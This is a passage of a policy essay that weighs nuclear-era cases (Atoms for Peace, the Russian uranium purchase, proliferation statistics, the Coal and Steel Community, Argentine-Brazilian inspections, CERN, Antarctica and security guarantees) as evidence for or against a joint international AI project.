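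The most convincing reading is therefore that Atoms for Peace was both sincere and propaganda. Hatz, a peace researcher who has compared Atoms for Peace with AI governance, similarly describes it as a grand bargain that was also a Cold War strategy. Its sincerity makes the case more discouraging for a joint AI project. Eisenhower apparently wanted to slow the arms race and had great authority on military matters, yet he chose a plan that left his own weapons program alone. If the proposal had been pure propaganda, its failure to slow the race would prove little. Strauss, who had to run both programs, warned that Atoms for Peace "would not soon take precedence over Atoms for War", according to the official history as reproduced by Touran.

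The case cannot show what a working fissile material bank would have done, since nobody built one. If both states had contributed more material than they produced, their stocks would have shrunk. The case is evidence only against the hope that a modest civilian program would create enough trust for military cuts to follow within a few years.

### When reactors did burn bomb material

Something like Eisenhower's original idea happened forty years later. In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. That is enough for 20,000 bombs at 25 kg each, and 10,000 times the amount the Soviet Union had offered the IAEA in 1955.

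Russian plants diluted the uranium before shipping it. Weapons uranium is about 90% uranium-235, while most power reactors need less than 5%, so each kilogram of weapons uranium made nearly 30 kg of reactor fuel. American power companies used this fuel for almost two decades, until the last shipment in December 2013. For much of that time, it supplied about a tenth of US electricity.

The uranium deal sent material from Russian warheads to civilian reactors only after the arms race had ended. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1987 to scrap their medium-range missiles and in July 1991 to cut their long-range forces. The Soviet Union broke up that December, and the deal came 14 months later. By then Russia had thousands of warheads it no longer wanted, very little money, and stores of bomb material that caused widespread concern.

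The purchase still gave Russia a reason to dismantle warheads instead of storing them, and it paid the salaries of nuclear workers who might otherwise have sold their skills elsewhere. It also made the cuts harder to reverse, because anyone who wanted to use the uranium in weapons would have to enrich it again. But Russia sold only what it considered surplus and kept enough material for thousands of weapons.

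A joint AI project could not easily copy this success. Uranium used in a reactor can't also be used in a bomb, but a member that shares a model still has it. Computing power is more like uranium, since a chip doing the project's work can't also train a military model. A large enough contribution of chips could therefore shrink separate defense programs in a way that sharing models could not. However, turning reactor fuel into bomb material requires an enrichment plant, while a government with the data center on its own territory could probably switch its chips to military work within days.

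## Statistical studies: does civilian nuclear cooperation feed weapons programs?

Atoms for Peace did not slow the growth of the superpowers' arsenals, but it helped spread reactors, fuel and training to dozens of other countries, and a few of those countries later built bombs. Researchers have used this history to test whether civilian nuclear help makes a military program more likely. They compare countries that received help with those that did not, year by year, and check which started or finished a weapons program. Their findings conflict, mostly because they count different things as help.

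### Why civilian help could push either way

Civilian nuclear assistance can make a bomb cheaper to build. A country with reactors has trained engineers, and its reactors make plutonium as they run. It may also want an enrichment plant, which concentrates uranium for fuel, or a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel. Both can produce bomb material, and the energy program gives the government a peaceful reason to buy them. The country's nuclear agency may also lobby for a weapons program to get a bigger budget.

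But an energy program also brings inspectors into the country's plants and gives foreign intelligence agencies buildings to watch and purchases to follow. The country probably also depends on imported fuel, which suppliers can cut off. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller counts 31 countries with working nuclear energy programs but only 12 that make fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

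Sweden experienced both effects. It planned its energy program in the late 1940s partly to get plutonium for weapons. But its reactors needed heavy water from the United States, and using that water to make bombs would have violated the spirit of an agreement with Washington. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that reactors running on American enriched uranium would be cheaper, although they would bring American inspections. The United States kept the price of that fuel low to encourage such choices. Sweden had other reasons to stop pursuing the bomb, but its civilian program had given Washington influence over its military one.

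Taiwan had a weapons program when its officials met in 1977 to discuss American pressure. Most of them said Taiwan had to give in, because nuclear power would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan also relied on American protection, so fuel was only part of the reason.

### What the studies found

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) uses the broadest definition of civilian nuclear help, covering more than 2,000 agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received this help were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed in building weapons, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann thinks even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raises the risk.

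In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) looked only at "sensitive" help, which means bomb material, weapon designs, or assistance with enrichment or reprocessing plants. His data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. Twelve countries received such help, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had nuclear weapons by 2000. After he allowed for wealth, industry, rivals and allies, sensitive help raised the risk of getting the bomb by 711%, to about eight times what it would otherwise have been. His standard error implies a 95% range from about 2 times to 28 times, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

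Kroenig also tested help building ordinary research and power reactors, and got the opposite result. Countries that received it seemed less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, though the effect was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. He suggests that some states may have accepted reactors in exchange for giving up the bomb. The finding is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's view of reactors. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) discussed Fuhrmann's article in the same journal, in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, but the debate continued.

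The IAEA also gives countries technical help, which people expected to discourage weapons programs by satisfying states' demand for peaceful technology (Gartzke and Kroenig 2014). Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow tested this idea in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). According to Miller's summary, they found that states that received the agency's help with producing and processing nuclear fuel were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. This is especially relevant to a civilian joint AI project because the help came from an international body with a peaceful mandate. The help may well have satisfied states' demand for peaceful technology, but their demand for bombs was separate.

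Miller himself studied only power reactors. His data run from 1954, when the first one began supplying a public grid, to 2000. The rates he reports imply the following counts, in which a country-year is one country observed for one year and the last row is part of the row above it:

| Situation that year | Country-years | Weapons programs started | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
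| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| Power reactor already operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |

The rate in the middle row is two and a half times as high as in the first row, but nuclear energy may not be the reason. Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build anyway. After Miller allowed for this, a country with an energy program had 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons program, a difference that could easily be chance. A large industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven. Across nine versions of the analysis, he found no clear effect of energy programs, and seven of the nine estimates were negative.

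He also checked how many of 17 weapons programs succeeded. Countries with a nuclear energy program got the bomb in 4 of 9 cases, compared with 3 of 8 for countries without one.

Miller's evidence for the restraining effects is stronger. Among countries seeking the bomb, those with nuclear energy programs faced American sanctions in 29% of years, compared with 8.9% for those without. He also examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries' weapons programs. The agencies underestimated the weapons program in 51.5% of assessments of countries without nuclear energy programs, but in only 14.8% of assessments of countries with them. The American government may have been slower to declassify its embarrassing errors, which could distort these figures.

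### Few bombs and difficult cases

All these results depend on very few events. Kroenig's finding holds if he removes any one of China, Israel and Pakistan, but not if he removes any two. The finding could still be right, since removing two leaves a single success among the recipients, which could hardly show a pattern. But a figure like 711% depends on two or three countries.

Miller's finding of no clear effect has the same weakness, because a study of 15 weapons programs could miss a real increase in risk. He replies that a hidden effect would probably show up as a large but uncertain increase, but most of his estimates were small and negative. His reply is a fair argument against a very large effect, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

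The results also depend heavily on how individual countries are classified. Iran began building a power reactor in 1975 and stopped work during its war with Iraq, when it also started its weapons program. Miller counts Iran as having an energy program at that point, though he doubts that he should. In his simplest model, energy programs multiply the odds of starting a weapons program by about 2.7 with Iran included and 2.1 without it, and the second figure could easily be due to chance.

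North Korea is even harder to classify. A US-led group began building it a power reactor in 2002 and stopped the next year, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. If those few months of construction count as an energy program, the success rate is 50% for weapons programs in countries with an energy program and about 29% for those in countries without one, which looks like a substantial advantage. Other researchers' lists of weapons programs mostly show no such advantage.

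Researchers also disagree about what makes a reactor civilian. Sokolski (2024), in *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace*, argues that peaceful plants can serve as "bomb starter kits", and his examples include Israel's reactor at Dimona. Miller treats Israel as a country with no energy program, because it built Dimona in secret with French help and did not use it to generate electricity. Sokolski's examples therefore contradict Miller's statistics less directly than they seem to.

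It is also hard to tell whether the help or the wish for a bomb came first. A government that wants weapons has good reason to ask for reactors. France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all began building power reactors after they had started weapons programs. Fuhrmann found in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) that suppliers also choose whom to help, mostly for strategic reasons. Kroenig's research similarly suggests that states give sensitive help to countries that share an enemy with them. Those countries would probably have wanted weapons even without the help.

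Kroenig tried to deal with this by pairing recipients with similar countries that got no help, and the effect became larger. Pairing can match countries on wealth or rivalries, but not on a secret wish for a bomb. His comparison among 18 countries that already had weapons programs is more convincing, since presumably all of them wanted one. Sensitive help still more than quadrupled the risk of success in that group. The evidence therefore seems fairly good that such help makes a determined state more likely to succeed. There is much less evidence that ordinary reactors make a state start wanting bombs.

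### India

India is a good test because it received more than enough civilian help. In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to supply a research reactor called Cirus, with generous financing. In February 1955, four years before the reactor was finished, the United States sold India 10 tons of heavy water, which Cirus needed to sustain its chain reaction. Washington was in a hurry because it feared India would move closer to the Soviet Union and China, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*.

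American officials never suspected Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear program, of trying to make a bomb, despite warning signs. In January 1955 he asked an American official for technical information on the effects of nuclear explosions. In May he turned down a standard research reactor and asked for a power reactor without the usual safeguards, which he called "more or less of an insult to India's peaceful intentions". The Americans refused both requests. That September the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main advisory committee, warned the State Department that without effective controls even India would "go into the weapons business" once it had plutonium.

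The United States gave India more than $93 million in nuclear loans and grants between 1954 and 1974. Three quarters of it went to the power station at Tarapur, but the plutonium for India's first nuclear explosion, in May 1974, came from the Cirus reactor. American law required countries that received nuclear exports to promise not to use them for weapons. India called its test a "peaceful" explosion, so it could claim to have kept its promise. A peaceful-use clause for AI would be open to the same argument unless the parties agreed in advance on what "peaceful" meant.

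India might have built a bomb without this help, because it had lost a border war to China in 1962 and China tested a bomb two years later. But foreign help made the work much cheaper and probably quicker. This fits Fuhrmann's finding that civilian help is most dangerous when the recipient also faces a threat.

Cirus also shows why the statistical studies can disagree without any of them being careless:

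| Study | Does the help with Cirus count? |
|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Yes, as civilian cooperation |
| Kroenig | Not as sensitive help, because it was only a reactor |
| Brown and Kaplow | No, because it did not come from the IAEA |
| Miller | No, because a research reactor is not an energy program |

So only one of the four studies, Fuhrmann's, counts the help with Cirus in its main measure, although Cirus is the most famous case of a civilian reactor leading to a bomb. Miller has a good reason to leave research reactors out, since many countries have had one without ever building power stations or bombs. But his conclusion is only about nuclear energy programs, so it does not show that civilian cooperation in general is harmless.

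India's 1974 nuclear test led supplier countries to tighten their rules. From 1978 the United States would export nuclear technology only to countries that accepted inspections at all their nuclear facilities, and the other main suppliers adopted the same rule in 1992. According to the Arms Control Association, safeguards and related controls detected and stopped military diversion in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. Civilian help may therefore be less risky now than in the 1950s, but only because governments put a lot of work into these controls.

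### What carries over to AI

These studies are about states that start a weapons program or get their first bomb. The United States and China already have military AI, so spillover from a joint project would improve their programs or make them cheaper, which none of these datasets measures. The studies are more informative about a smaller member, such as a middle power that has never trained a frontier model but might learn enough from the project to start its own defense program.

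A civilian reactor is also much further from a bomb than a general-purpose AI model is from military software. A state that diverts used reactor fuel still needs a reprocessing plant and a working weapon design, whereas a state with a frontier model's weights can start adapting the model to military work almost immediately. Sharing the weights therefore seems closer to Kroenig's sensitive help than to supplying an ordinary reactor, although his eightfold figure is much too specific to nuclear history to apply to AI.

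Giving members hosted access to the project's model is more like selling them reactor fuel. The project could threaten to cut off a member that broke the rules, much as Washington threatened to cut off Taiwan. The threat would work best on members with no good alternative. It would probably not work on the United States, whose military can buy models from several American companies.

The restraints in the nuclear case also needed someone willing to enforce them. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all got the bomb while they had energy programs, and in each case sanctions were absent or weak. The United States did not threaten France. It waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities. South African leaders thought that giving up their weapons would not end sanctions, which were also a response to apartheid. Enforcement would be even harder in an exclusive AI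 project among rivals, because its most powerful members would have to punish each other. A non-exclusive project would not need to punish members for having separate defense programs, because its rules would allow them.

For these reasons, the near-zero effect Miller found is probably too optimistic for AI. He thinks energy programs make it technically easier but politically harder to build bombs, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. With AI, the technical help would be greater and the political restraint probably weaker.

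Better detection may not calm rivals either. American intelligence agencies underestimated countries with nuclear energy programs less often than other countries, but overestimated them much more often, in 48.1% of assessments compared with 15.2%. Their assessments were correct about a third of the time for both groups, though the record was apparently better for countries whose reactors were already running. A false alarm can help a government trying to stop small states from getting the bomb, because it leads to early pressure, but it could lead two states that already fear each other's military AI to spend more.

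A state can also benefit from being able to build a weapon without building it. Miller cites data on 21 countries that developed enrichment or reprocessing plants but never acquired the bomb, and 15 of them had energy programs. Japan is the best-known example. These countries count as successes in the statistics, and none of them can start a nuclear war. But their neighbours know they could arm fairly quickly, which may give these countries extra bargaining power. Members of a joint AI project would be in a similar position if they had the weights and their own trained engineers. Their rivals would have more reason to worry than Japan's neighbours do, because a state could turn a model to military use in days or weeks.

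## Cases in which joint civilian programs went with the end of a rivalry

France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945 and have not come close to a fourth since. Argentina and Brazil both began secret nuclear work in the late 1970s, and each now lets the other's inspectors into its plants. In both cases, the governments put a technology with military uses under a common authority around the time their rivalry ended. This is the best historical evidence for pooling, but it is not clear whether pooling ended the rivalries or became possible because they were ending.

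Four questions help to separate these explanations: whether the rivalry eased before or after the pooling, whether the pooling covered the input that decided military strength, whether members could build outside the pool, and who protected them in the meantime.

### The European Coal and Steel Community

Tanks, guns and railways all took steel, and steelmakers needed coal. On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting all French and German coal and steel production under one authority, in an organization open to other European countries. He said this would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible" (European Union, *Schuman declaration May 1950*). He also described coal and steel regions that had long made munitions and had suffered most from them (CVCE, 1997). Shortly before the announcement, the French side told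 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, in a private letter that the aim was political and not economic, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *America's role in the creation of Europe's postwar prosperity*.

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty in April 1951. CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) describes an executive called the High Authority, whose nine members decided by majority vote and could not take instructions from any government. No country could have more than two of them. The High Authority's decisions were binding, and it could fine companies directly. It had four main powers:

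- **Investment.** It could make companies submit their investment plans in advance. If a plan depended on forbidden subsidies, the company could use only its own money.
- **Production.** In a slump it could set production quotas, with the agreement of the members' ministers, and fine companies that exceeded them.
- **Shortages.** The ministers could ration coal and steel by unanimous vote. If they failed to agree, the High Authority divided the supply among the members according to their consumption and exports, regardless of where the coal or steel came from.
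- **Prices.** It could require companies to publish their prices and could punish them for charging foreign buyers more.

Germany therefore had no first claim on German coal in a shortage. But these powers applied in the same way whether the steel went into bridges or tanks, and a member could still buy steel for its army.

The Community also did not make war materially impossible. Each country still had its mines and mills on its own territory, and fines would not have deterred a government preparing to invade its neighbour. The High Authority's main military value was probably as an early warning. A big arms program would have needed new furnaces or unusual amounts of steel, and officials from the other five countries would have had a good chance of noticing. A joint AI project would give its members a similar warning if new data centers needed its approval, at least while frontier training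 requires big ones.

#### American troops and NATO

The Franco-German military rivalry had mostly ended before 1950, because Germany had lost the war. The victors had disarmed and divided it, and West Germany had no army until 1955. According to VQR, talks in Bonn before Schuman's announcement had shown that West Germany was ready to take part. France feared a strong Germany ten or twenty years later. The occupying powers still controlled German heavy industry, but the United States wanted Germany to recover and was losing interest in supervising it. Schuman's plan let France replace controls it would soon lose with milder ones that applied to both countries and that Germany was willing to accept.

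France and West Germany relied on the United States for protection, not on the High Authority. France had been in NATO, the alliance that commits the United States to defend Western Europe, since 1949. The number of American troops in West Germany rose from about 100,000 in 1950 to roughly 250,000 a few years later. They were there to deter the Soviet Union, but they also reassured France, since a German government could hardly have planned an invasion with so many American troops in the country. The troops also protected West Germany while it could not protect itself.

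The same six states soon tried to pool their armies too. In May 1952 they signed a treaty for a European Defence Community, whose joint army would include German soldiers. The French parliament rejected it in August 1954. West Germany joined NATO in 1955 with its own army, after promising not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. France kept its national forces and tested an atomic bomb in 1960. So France still wanted a separate defense program, although it had proposed the coal and steel pool and no longer expected to fight Germany.

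#### Why did the governments do it?

Scholars disagree about what caused European integration. In *Europe United*, Rosato (2010) argues that France and West Germany were balancing against the Soviet Union and each other. Critics have asked why, if an imbalance of power is enough, the smaller countries of North and Central America never formed a similar community against the United States. Moravcsik, who criticizes the book in *Did Power Politics Cause European Integration?* (2013), gives commercial interests the leading role in his other work. The economic historian Alan Milward argued that governments gave up some powers to provide growth and welfare that they could not have delivered alone.

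If Rosato is right, the two countries pooled their industries partly because they faced a much stronger common enemy, which the United States and China do not have. The economic explanations are more encouraging for a joint AI project, because it could also make its members richer. But on either account, the Community never had to stop an arms race between its own members, though it may well have kept one from starting again later.

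### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil are a closer parallel to two rivals developing the same technology, because both had active nuclear programs and neither had lost a war to the other. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) is the fullest record of how they came to inspect each other. It is based on a three-day meeting where former officials from both countries answered questions about newly declassified documents.

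| Year | Politics | Nuclear relations |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–78 | Bitter dispute over Brazil's Itaipu dam, just upstream of Argentina | First technical exchanges; both pursue enrichment and reprocessing outside international inspection |
| 1979 | The two countries and Paraguay settle the dam dispute | |
| 1980 | First visit to Argentina by a Brazilian president in over 40 years | First nuclear cooperation agreement (May) |
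| 1982–83 | Argentina loses the Falklands War and its military government falls | Argentina tells Brazil about its enrichment breakthrough before announcing it |
| 1985 | Brazil returns to civilian rule | Argentina proposes mutual inspection; Brazil accepts only a working group |
| 1987–88 | | The presidents visit each other's enrichment plants |
| 1990 | Newly elected presidents in both countries | Common accounting system and mutual inspections (November) |
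| 1991 | | Joint inspection agency (July) |

Argentina and Brazil concluded a nuclear agreement within a year of settling their dispute over a river dam, after officials had drafted such agreements four times between 1967 and 1979 without success. Both countries were still under military rule then, so the return of civilian government cannot explain how the cooperation began, though it helps explain how far it went. Raúl Alfonsín, who took office in Argentina in 1983, wanted to end his country's isolation and get control of its armed forces. José Sarney in Brazil was politically weak, and friendship with Argentina helped him assert himself against his own military.

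Money was short as well. Both countries had high inflation, and their finance ministries thought secret nuclear work was scaring off foreign investors.

The two governments also had a common opponent in the United States. Both refused full inspection, so the American export rules of 1978 cut them off from American nuclear exports, and Washington had persuaded West Germany not to give Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology. Argentine and Brazilian officials saw these rules as an attempt to keep their countries backward. By inspecting each other, they could reassure the world without submitting to a system they considered unfair. Paul Findley, an American congressman, had suggested a similar arrangement to both governments in 1977. Brazil dismissed it immediately, but Argentina kept returning to it for years.

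#### How dangerous was the rivalry?

Spektor's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (2015) divides researchers into two schools. One thinks the countries faced a real security dilemma, in which each developed nuclear technology as insurance against the other until Argentina became too weak to keep up. The other accepts that the two governments were suspicious of each other but thinks that neither was ever very afraid, and that both disliked American pressure more than they feared each other.

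The new documents mostly support the second school. Spektor found nobody on either side who feared the other country building a bomb enough to create a strong incentive for an arms race. Some Brazilian officers favored building one, but they never had much influence. The former officials' recollections are less reliable than the documents, because many of them had built their careers on the cooperation. Mallea and colleagues note that the officials tended to remember it as smoother than the written record shows.

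One episode could support either view. In 1986 news emerged that Cachimbo, a Brazilian military site, had deep shafts that looked suitable for testing a nuclear explosive. The Brazilian government denied this until 1990. Argentina knew about the site but kept cooperating. Perhaps six years of visits and agreements had built enough trust for cooperation to survive the discovery, as supporters of a joint AI project would hope. Or Argentina may never have been frightened enough to react. Argentine officials told interviewers that they had chosen "strategic patience" and were able to do so because their fears were minimal. That favors the second explanation, though their fears might have been greater without the earlier contacts.

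#### How the joint agency works

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, or ABACC, checks all the nuclear material in both countries. Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues (2021), in *30 years of ABACC*, count 50 sites in Argentina and 25 in Brazil, including five for enriching uranium. Inspectors from each country check the other's sites. The inspectors are not permanent staff, which keeps the agency small.

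The inspectors use nearly the same accounting method as the IAEA. They collect a plant's records at the agency's headquarters in Rio de Janeiro, check them against what they find on site, and write up their conclusions. Headquarters then reviews those conclusions. If staff cannot explain a discrepancy, the case goes to a commission of the two governments. A country that has broken the agreement must correct the violation.

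In 2020, despite the pandemic, ABACC carried out 114 inspections, which took 889 inspector-days. It now lists 98 inspectors, so at that rate each would work about nine days a year. This is very little effort compared with a nuclear arms race. The IAEA also inspects the sites, often at the same time, and has to reach its own conclusions. This protects outsiders in case the two neighbours agree to overlook each other's violations.

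Argentina and Brazil kept separate nuclear programs and let each other count the nuclear material in their plants. They had hoped to develop nuclear technology together, but little came of it, and people in both nuclear industries still regret the lost opportunity. Brazil's navy kept working on nuclear propulsion for submarines, which the agreement allows. This case is better evidence for mutual inspection of national programs than for a joint project.

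Some of the old competition also survives. According to a 2009 American diplomatic cable that Spektor quotes, Argentine officials said that if Brazil left the agency or developed a nuclear weapons capability, Argentina would not build a bomb but might build something like a nuclear-powered icebreaker to show what it could do. Spektor concludes that the agency manages mistrust but has not eliminated it. A speaker quoted by IPS attributes the agency's success largely to good relations between the two countries: "We have no conflicts."

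### CERN and the Antarctic Treaty

CERN's convention bars work for military requirements and requires the laboratory to publish its results. These rules have lasted for more than seventy years and are close to what Brundage wants for AI. One of CERN's main organizers, the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, had given up fission research during the Second World War to stay out of weapons work. In 1946 he turned down a professorship in Chicago because the secrecy there shocked him. These details come from Seifert's blog history of CERN, which is, by its own description, a "patchwork of inferences". Seifert also thinks American officials supported CERN partly to bring West Germany back into European science and to slow nuclear weapons programs in Europe, especially France's.

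If that was the American aim, CERN was poorly suited to it. Its accelerators made no useful amount of bomb material, and its members were free to build reactors at home. Britain had tested a bomb in 1952, two years before CERN was formally founded, and France tested one in 1960. Eight of the twelve founding members already belonged to NATO and West Germany was about to join, so most members were allies with little rivalry to end.

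The United States and the Soviet Union were open rivals when they and ten other states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, agreeing to use Antarctica only for peaceful purposes. The treaty bans military bases, exercises and weapons tests there, although soldiers may help with research. The original signatories can inspect any station on the continent at any time. Neither superpower would have granted that right at home, but both could accept it in Antarctica because they had nothing to hide there and little to gain by cheating.

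The Antarctic Treaty has kept weapons out of Antarctica, but it did not stop military rivalry between its members elsewhere. The American and Soviet arsenals kept growing. In 1982 Argentina and Britain, both original signatories, went to war over the Falkland Islands, which lie north of the area the treaty covers.

### The four questions

| | Coal and steel | Argentina and Brazil | CERN | Antarctica |
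|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the rivalry ease before or after pooling? | Mostly before | It began to ease before, then eased further alongside | Mostly before | The superpowers' rivalry did neither; it continued elsewhere |
| Did pooling cover the decisive military input? | Partly: steel, but not armies or atomic weapons | Yes, through inspection of all nuclear material | No | No |
| Could members build outside it? | Not coal or steel, but they could build weapons | Yes, under inspection and without nuclear explosives | Yes | Yes, anywhere else |
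| Who supplied their security? | American forces and NATO | Their own forces, with little fear of each other | NATO for most members | Their own forces and alliances |

None of the four is a clear case of pooling that came first and ended an active military rivalry. Argentina and Brazil come closest, because their inspections probably helped ease a rivalry that was already fairly mild.

These cases were also chosen because they succeeded, which makes pooling look better than it is. Suppose 100 pairs of countries are rivals and 20 try a joint civilian program. If a quarter of all rivalries fade within a generation anyway, five of those 20 pairs will become friends and look like successes, even if the programs did nothing. Another 20 pairs will become friends without a joint program, as Britain and the United States did around 1900. A list of successes also leaves out joint programs that didn't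 stop military competition. Soviet and American crews flew together in space, for example, but their governments kept building anti-satellite weapons.

The Argentine-Brazilian model has also failed to spread. *Keeping the Lid on Nuclear Arms* (New Scientist, August 1991) reported that Pakistan had praised it as a possible model for talks with India, but both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998. A fair test of pooling would compare all the rivals that tried it with similar rivals that did not, and nobody seems to have done this for joint civilian programs.

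### What the United States and China have in common with these cases

Some of the conditions are present. Inspectors can count chips and data centers much as they could count steel or uranium, and an exclusive project could control them more tightly than the High Authority controlled steel. Both countries could also expect large economic gains from working together. Both have nuclear weapons, so neither needs another country to protect it from invasion.

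Taiwan is probably the biggest difference between the US-China rivalry and the one between Argentina and Brazil. Argentina and Brazil had to settle a dispute over a dam before they could cooperate on nuclear technology, and they could do that by dividing the use of a river. No comparable compromise over Taiwan is in sight. US and Chinese military plans show that the wider rivalry is not easing either.

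Those plans also involve weapons and software that already exist. Argentina and Brazil could open their plants fairly safely because neither had a bomb to hide. The Pentagon and the Chinese military are already putting AI into their forces, so each would show inspectors something that matters in a war. Alfonsín and Sarney also wanted to spend less on nuclear technology, whereas the American government wants to spend much more on military AI.

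France and West Germany both feared the Soviet Union, and Argentina and Brazil both resisted American pressure. The United States and China have no stronger state to unite against. The best candidate for a common danger is AI itself. If both governments came to fear losing control of it more than they feared each other, they would have a strong reason to cooperate. The designers of the Multinational AGI Consortium are more or less counting on this. It might work, but none of these four cases shows whether it would.

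The United States and China could copy some of Argentina and Brazil's early steps without setting up a joint project. Argentina told Brazil about its enrichment breakthrough before announcing it publicly, and later invited the Brazilian president to see the plant. An American president could warn Beijing before a company released a model with alarming new hacking abilities, or invite Chinese engineers to tour a data center. Argentina and Brazil took eleven years to go from their first nuclear agreement to a working inspection agency, and frontier AI will probably change beyond recognition in much less time.

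## Security guarantees as a substitute for national military programs

France could put its coal and steel under a common authority with West Germany partly because American troops were protecting both countries. A state that trusts a stronger ally's commitment to defend it needs fewer weapons of its own, and perhaps less military AI. Such security guarantees might therefore reduce the demand for military AI that a civilian project leaves unmet.

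Nuclear weapons provide the best evidence on whether security guarantees can replace national military programs, because the United States has promised to defend dozens of countries and has usually wanted them not to build the bomb. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might be able to make nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Writing in Asterisk, Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy partly credits guarantees for this, along with export controls, sanctions and a growing norm against the bomb. The lessons he draws for AI concern regulation, choke points and norms rather than guarantees.

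### Three reasons to build a bomb

A security guarantee can remove a state's demand for a weapon only if the state wants the weapon out of fear. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, describes three motives. The first is security against a rival, which an ally's protection could provide. The second is domestic politics, in which scientists, officers or politicians want a weapons program for their own benefit and look for a threat to justify it. The third is prestige. Sagan compares weapons to national airlines, which some poor countries run at a loss because their leaders think a modern state must have one.

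His main example of domestic politics driving a nuclear program is India's 1974 test. After China tested a bomb in 1964, India made no consistent effort to get a security guarantee, and its officials rejected protection from a single power because India was non-aligned. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the test with a few advisers and nuclear scientists. The defense minister reportedly learned of the final decision ten days before the explosion, and the foreign minister 48 hours before. Gandhi was facing a recession, riots and a rail strike, and her public support rose by a third in the month after the test. Nobody knows her reasons for certain, but a promise to defend India from China would not have helped with the recession, the riots or the strike.

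South Africa fits the security motive better. President F. W. de Klerk said the country had built six bombs partly because it could not rely on outside help if someone attacked it. The government reportedly planned to announce its arsenal in a crisis, and perhaps test a weapon over the ocean, hoping to shock the United States into intervening. So it wanted the bomb partly to get American protection.

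Sagan warns that leaders always have reason to cite national security for their decisions, and that scholars often start from a decision and then look for a threat that explains it. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a 2025 reply, argues that security considerations also shape the other two motives. Either way, a security guarantee can fail because the state wanted something other than security.

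### What the statistics show

Many countries aligned with the United States have considered getting nuclear weapons, but this doesn't show that security guarantees fail to discourage them. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, counts about thirty states that have at least considered getting nuclear weapons since 1945, over half of them aligned with the United States. The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy found that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued the bomb during the Cold War, according to Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*. However, the United States tends to protect countries that are in danger, and those countries would have been more likely to want a bomb even without a guarantee.

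Studies that try to correct for this reach different conclusions. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2014) combines statistics with a case study of South Korea and concludes that guarantees make states significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* (Narang, 2014) summarizes the other studies. Two earlier ones found that allies of nuclear powers were less likely to get nuclear weapons but found no clear effect on whether they tried. Others, including one of Fuhrmann's, found that allies were more likely to start a program or to succeed.

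In *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, Reiter (2014) found strong evidence that stationing nuclear weapons in an ally's country reduces that ally's motive to build its own, very limited evidence that alliances do so, and no evidence that stationing troops there does.

Lanoszka thinks troops matter most, because allies treat them as visible proof of the security guarantee and panic when they leave. The two findings may be compatible, because the United States sends the most troops to the most dangerous places, which would hide their calming effect in the statistics, and because Lanoszka's argument is mainly about sudden withdrawals.

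The measures that reassure an ally may also differ from those that deter its enemy. *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) found that stationing nuclear weapons in an allied country does little to prevent armed conflict compared with the alliance itself. Denis Healey, a British defense minister in the 1960s, said that a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but reassuring the Europeans took 95%. An attacker will not accept even a small risk of nuclear war, but an ally needs to be nearly certain of help.

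Narang compared treaties with each other, using 67 defense pacts that covered 64 protected states between 1950 and 2001. He tested three features that make a promise more costly and therefore perhaps more believable:

| Feature of the treaty | Ally's military spending, as a share of its economy | Ally's likelihood of pursuing the bomb in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| Precise conditions for when it applies | About 16% lower | 12.6% lower |
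| Economic cooperation | About 10% lower | 11.7% lower |
| Close military integration, such as a joint command | About 13% lower | 19.7% lower |

These are preliminary results from a seminar draft, and several are statistically weak. Countries that agree to a joint command may already have trusted each other. The last column shows a modest effect on a small yearly risk. If that risk were 2%, an illustrative number, a 19.7% reduction would lower it to 1.6%. The chance of pursuing the bomb at some point in thirty years would then be 38% instead of 45%.

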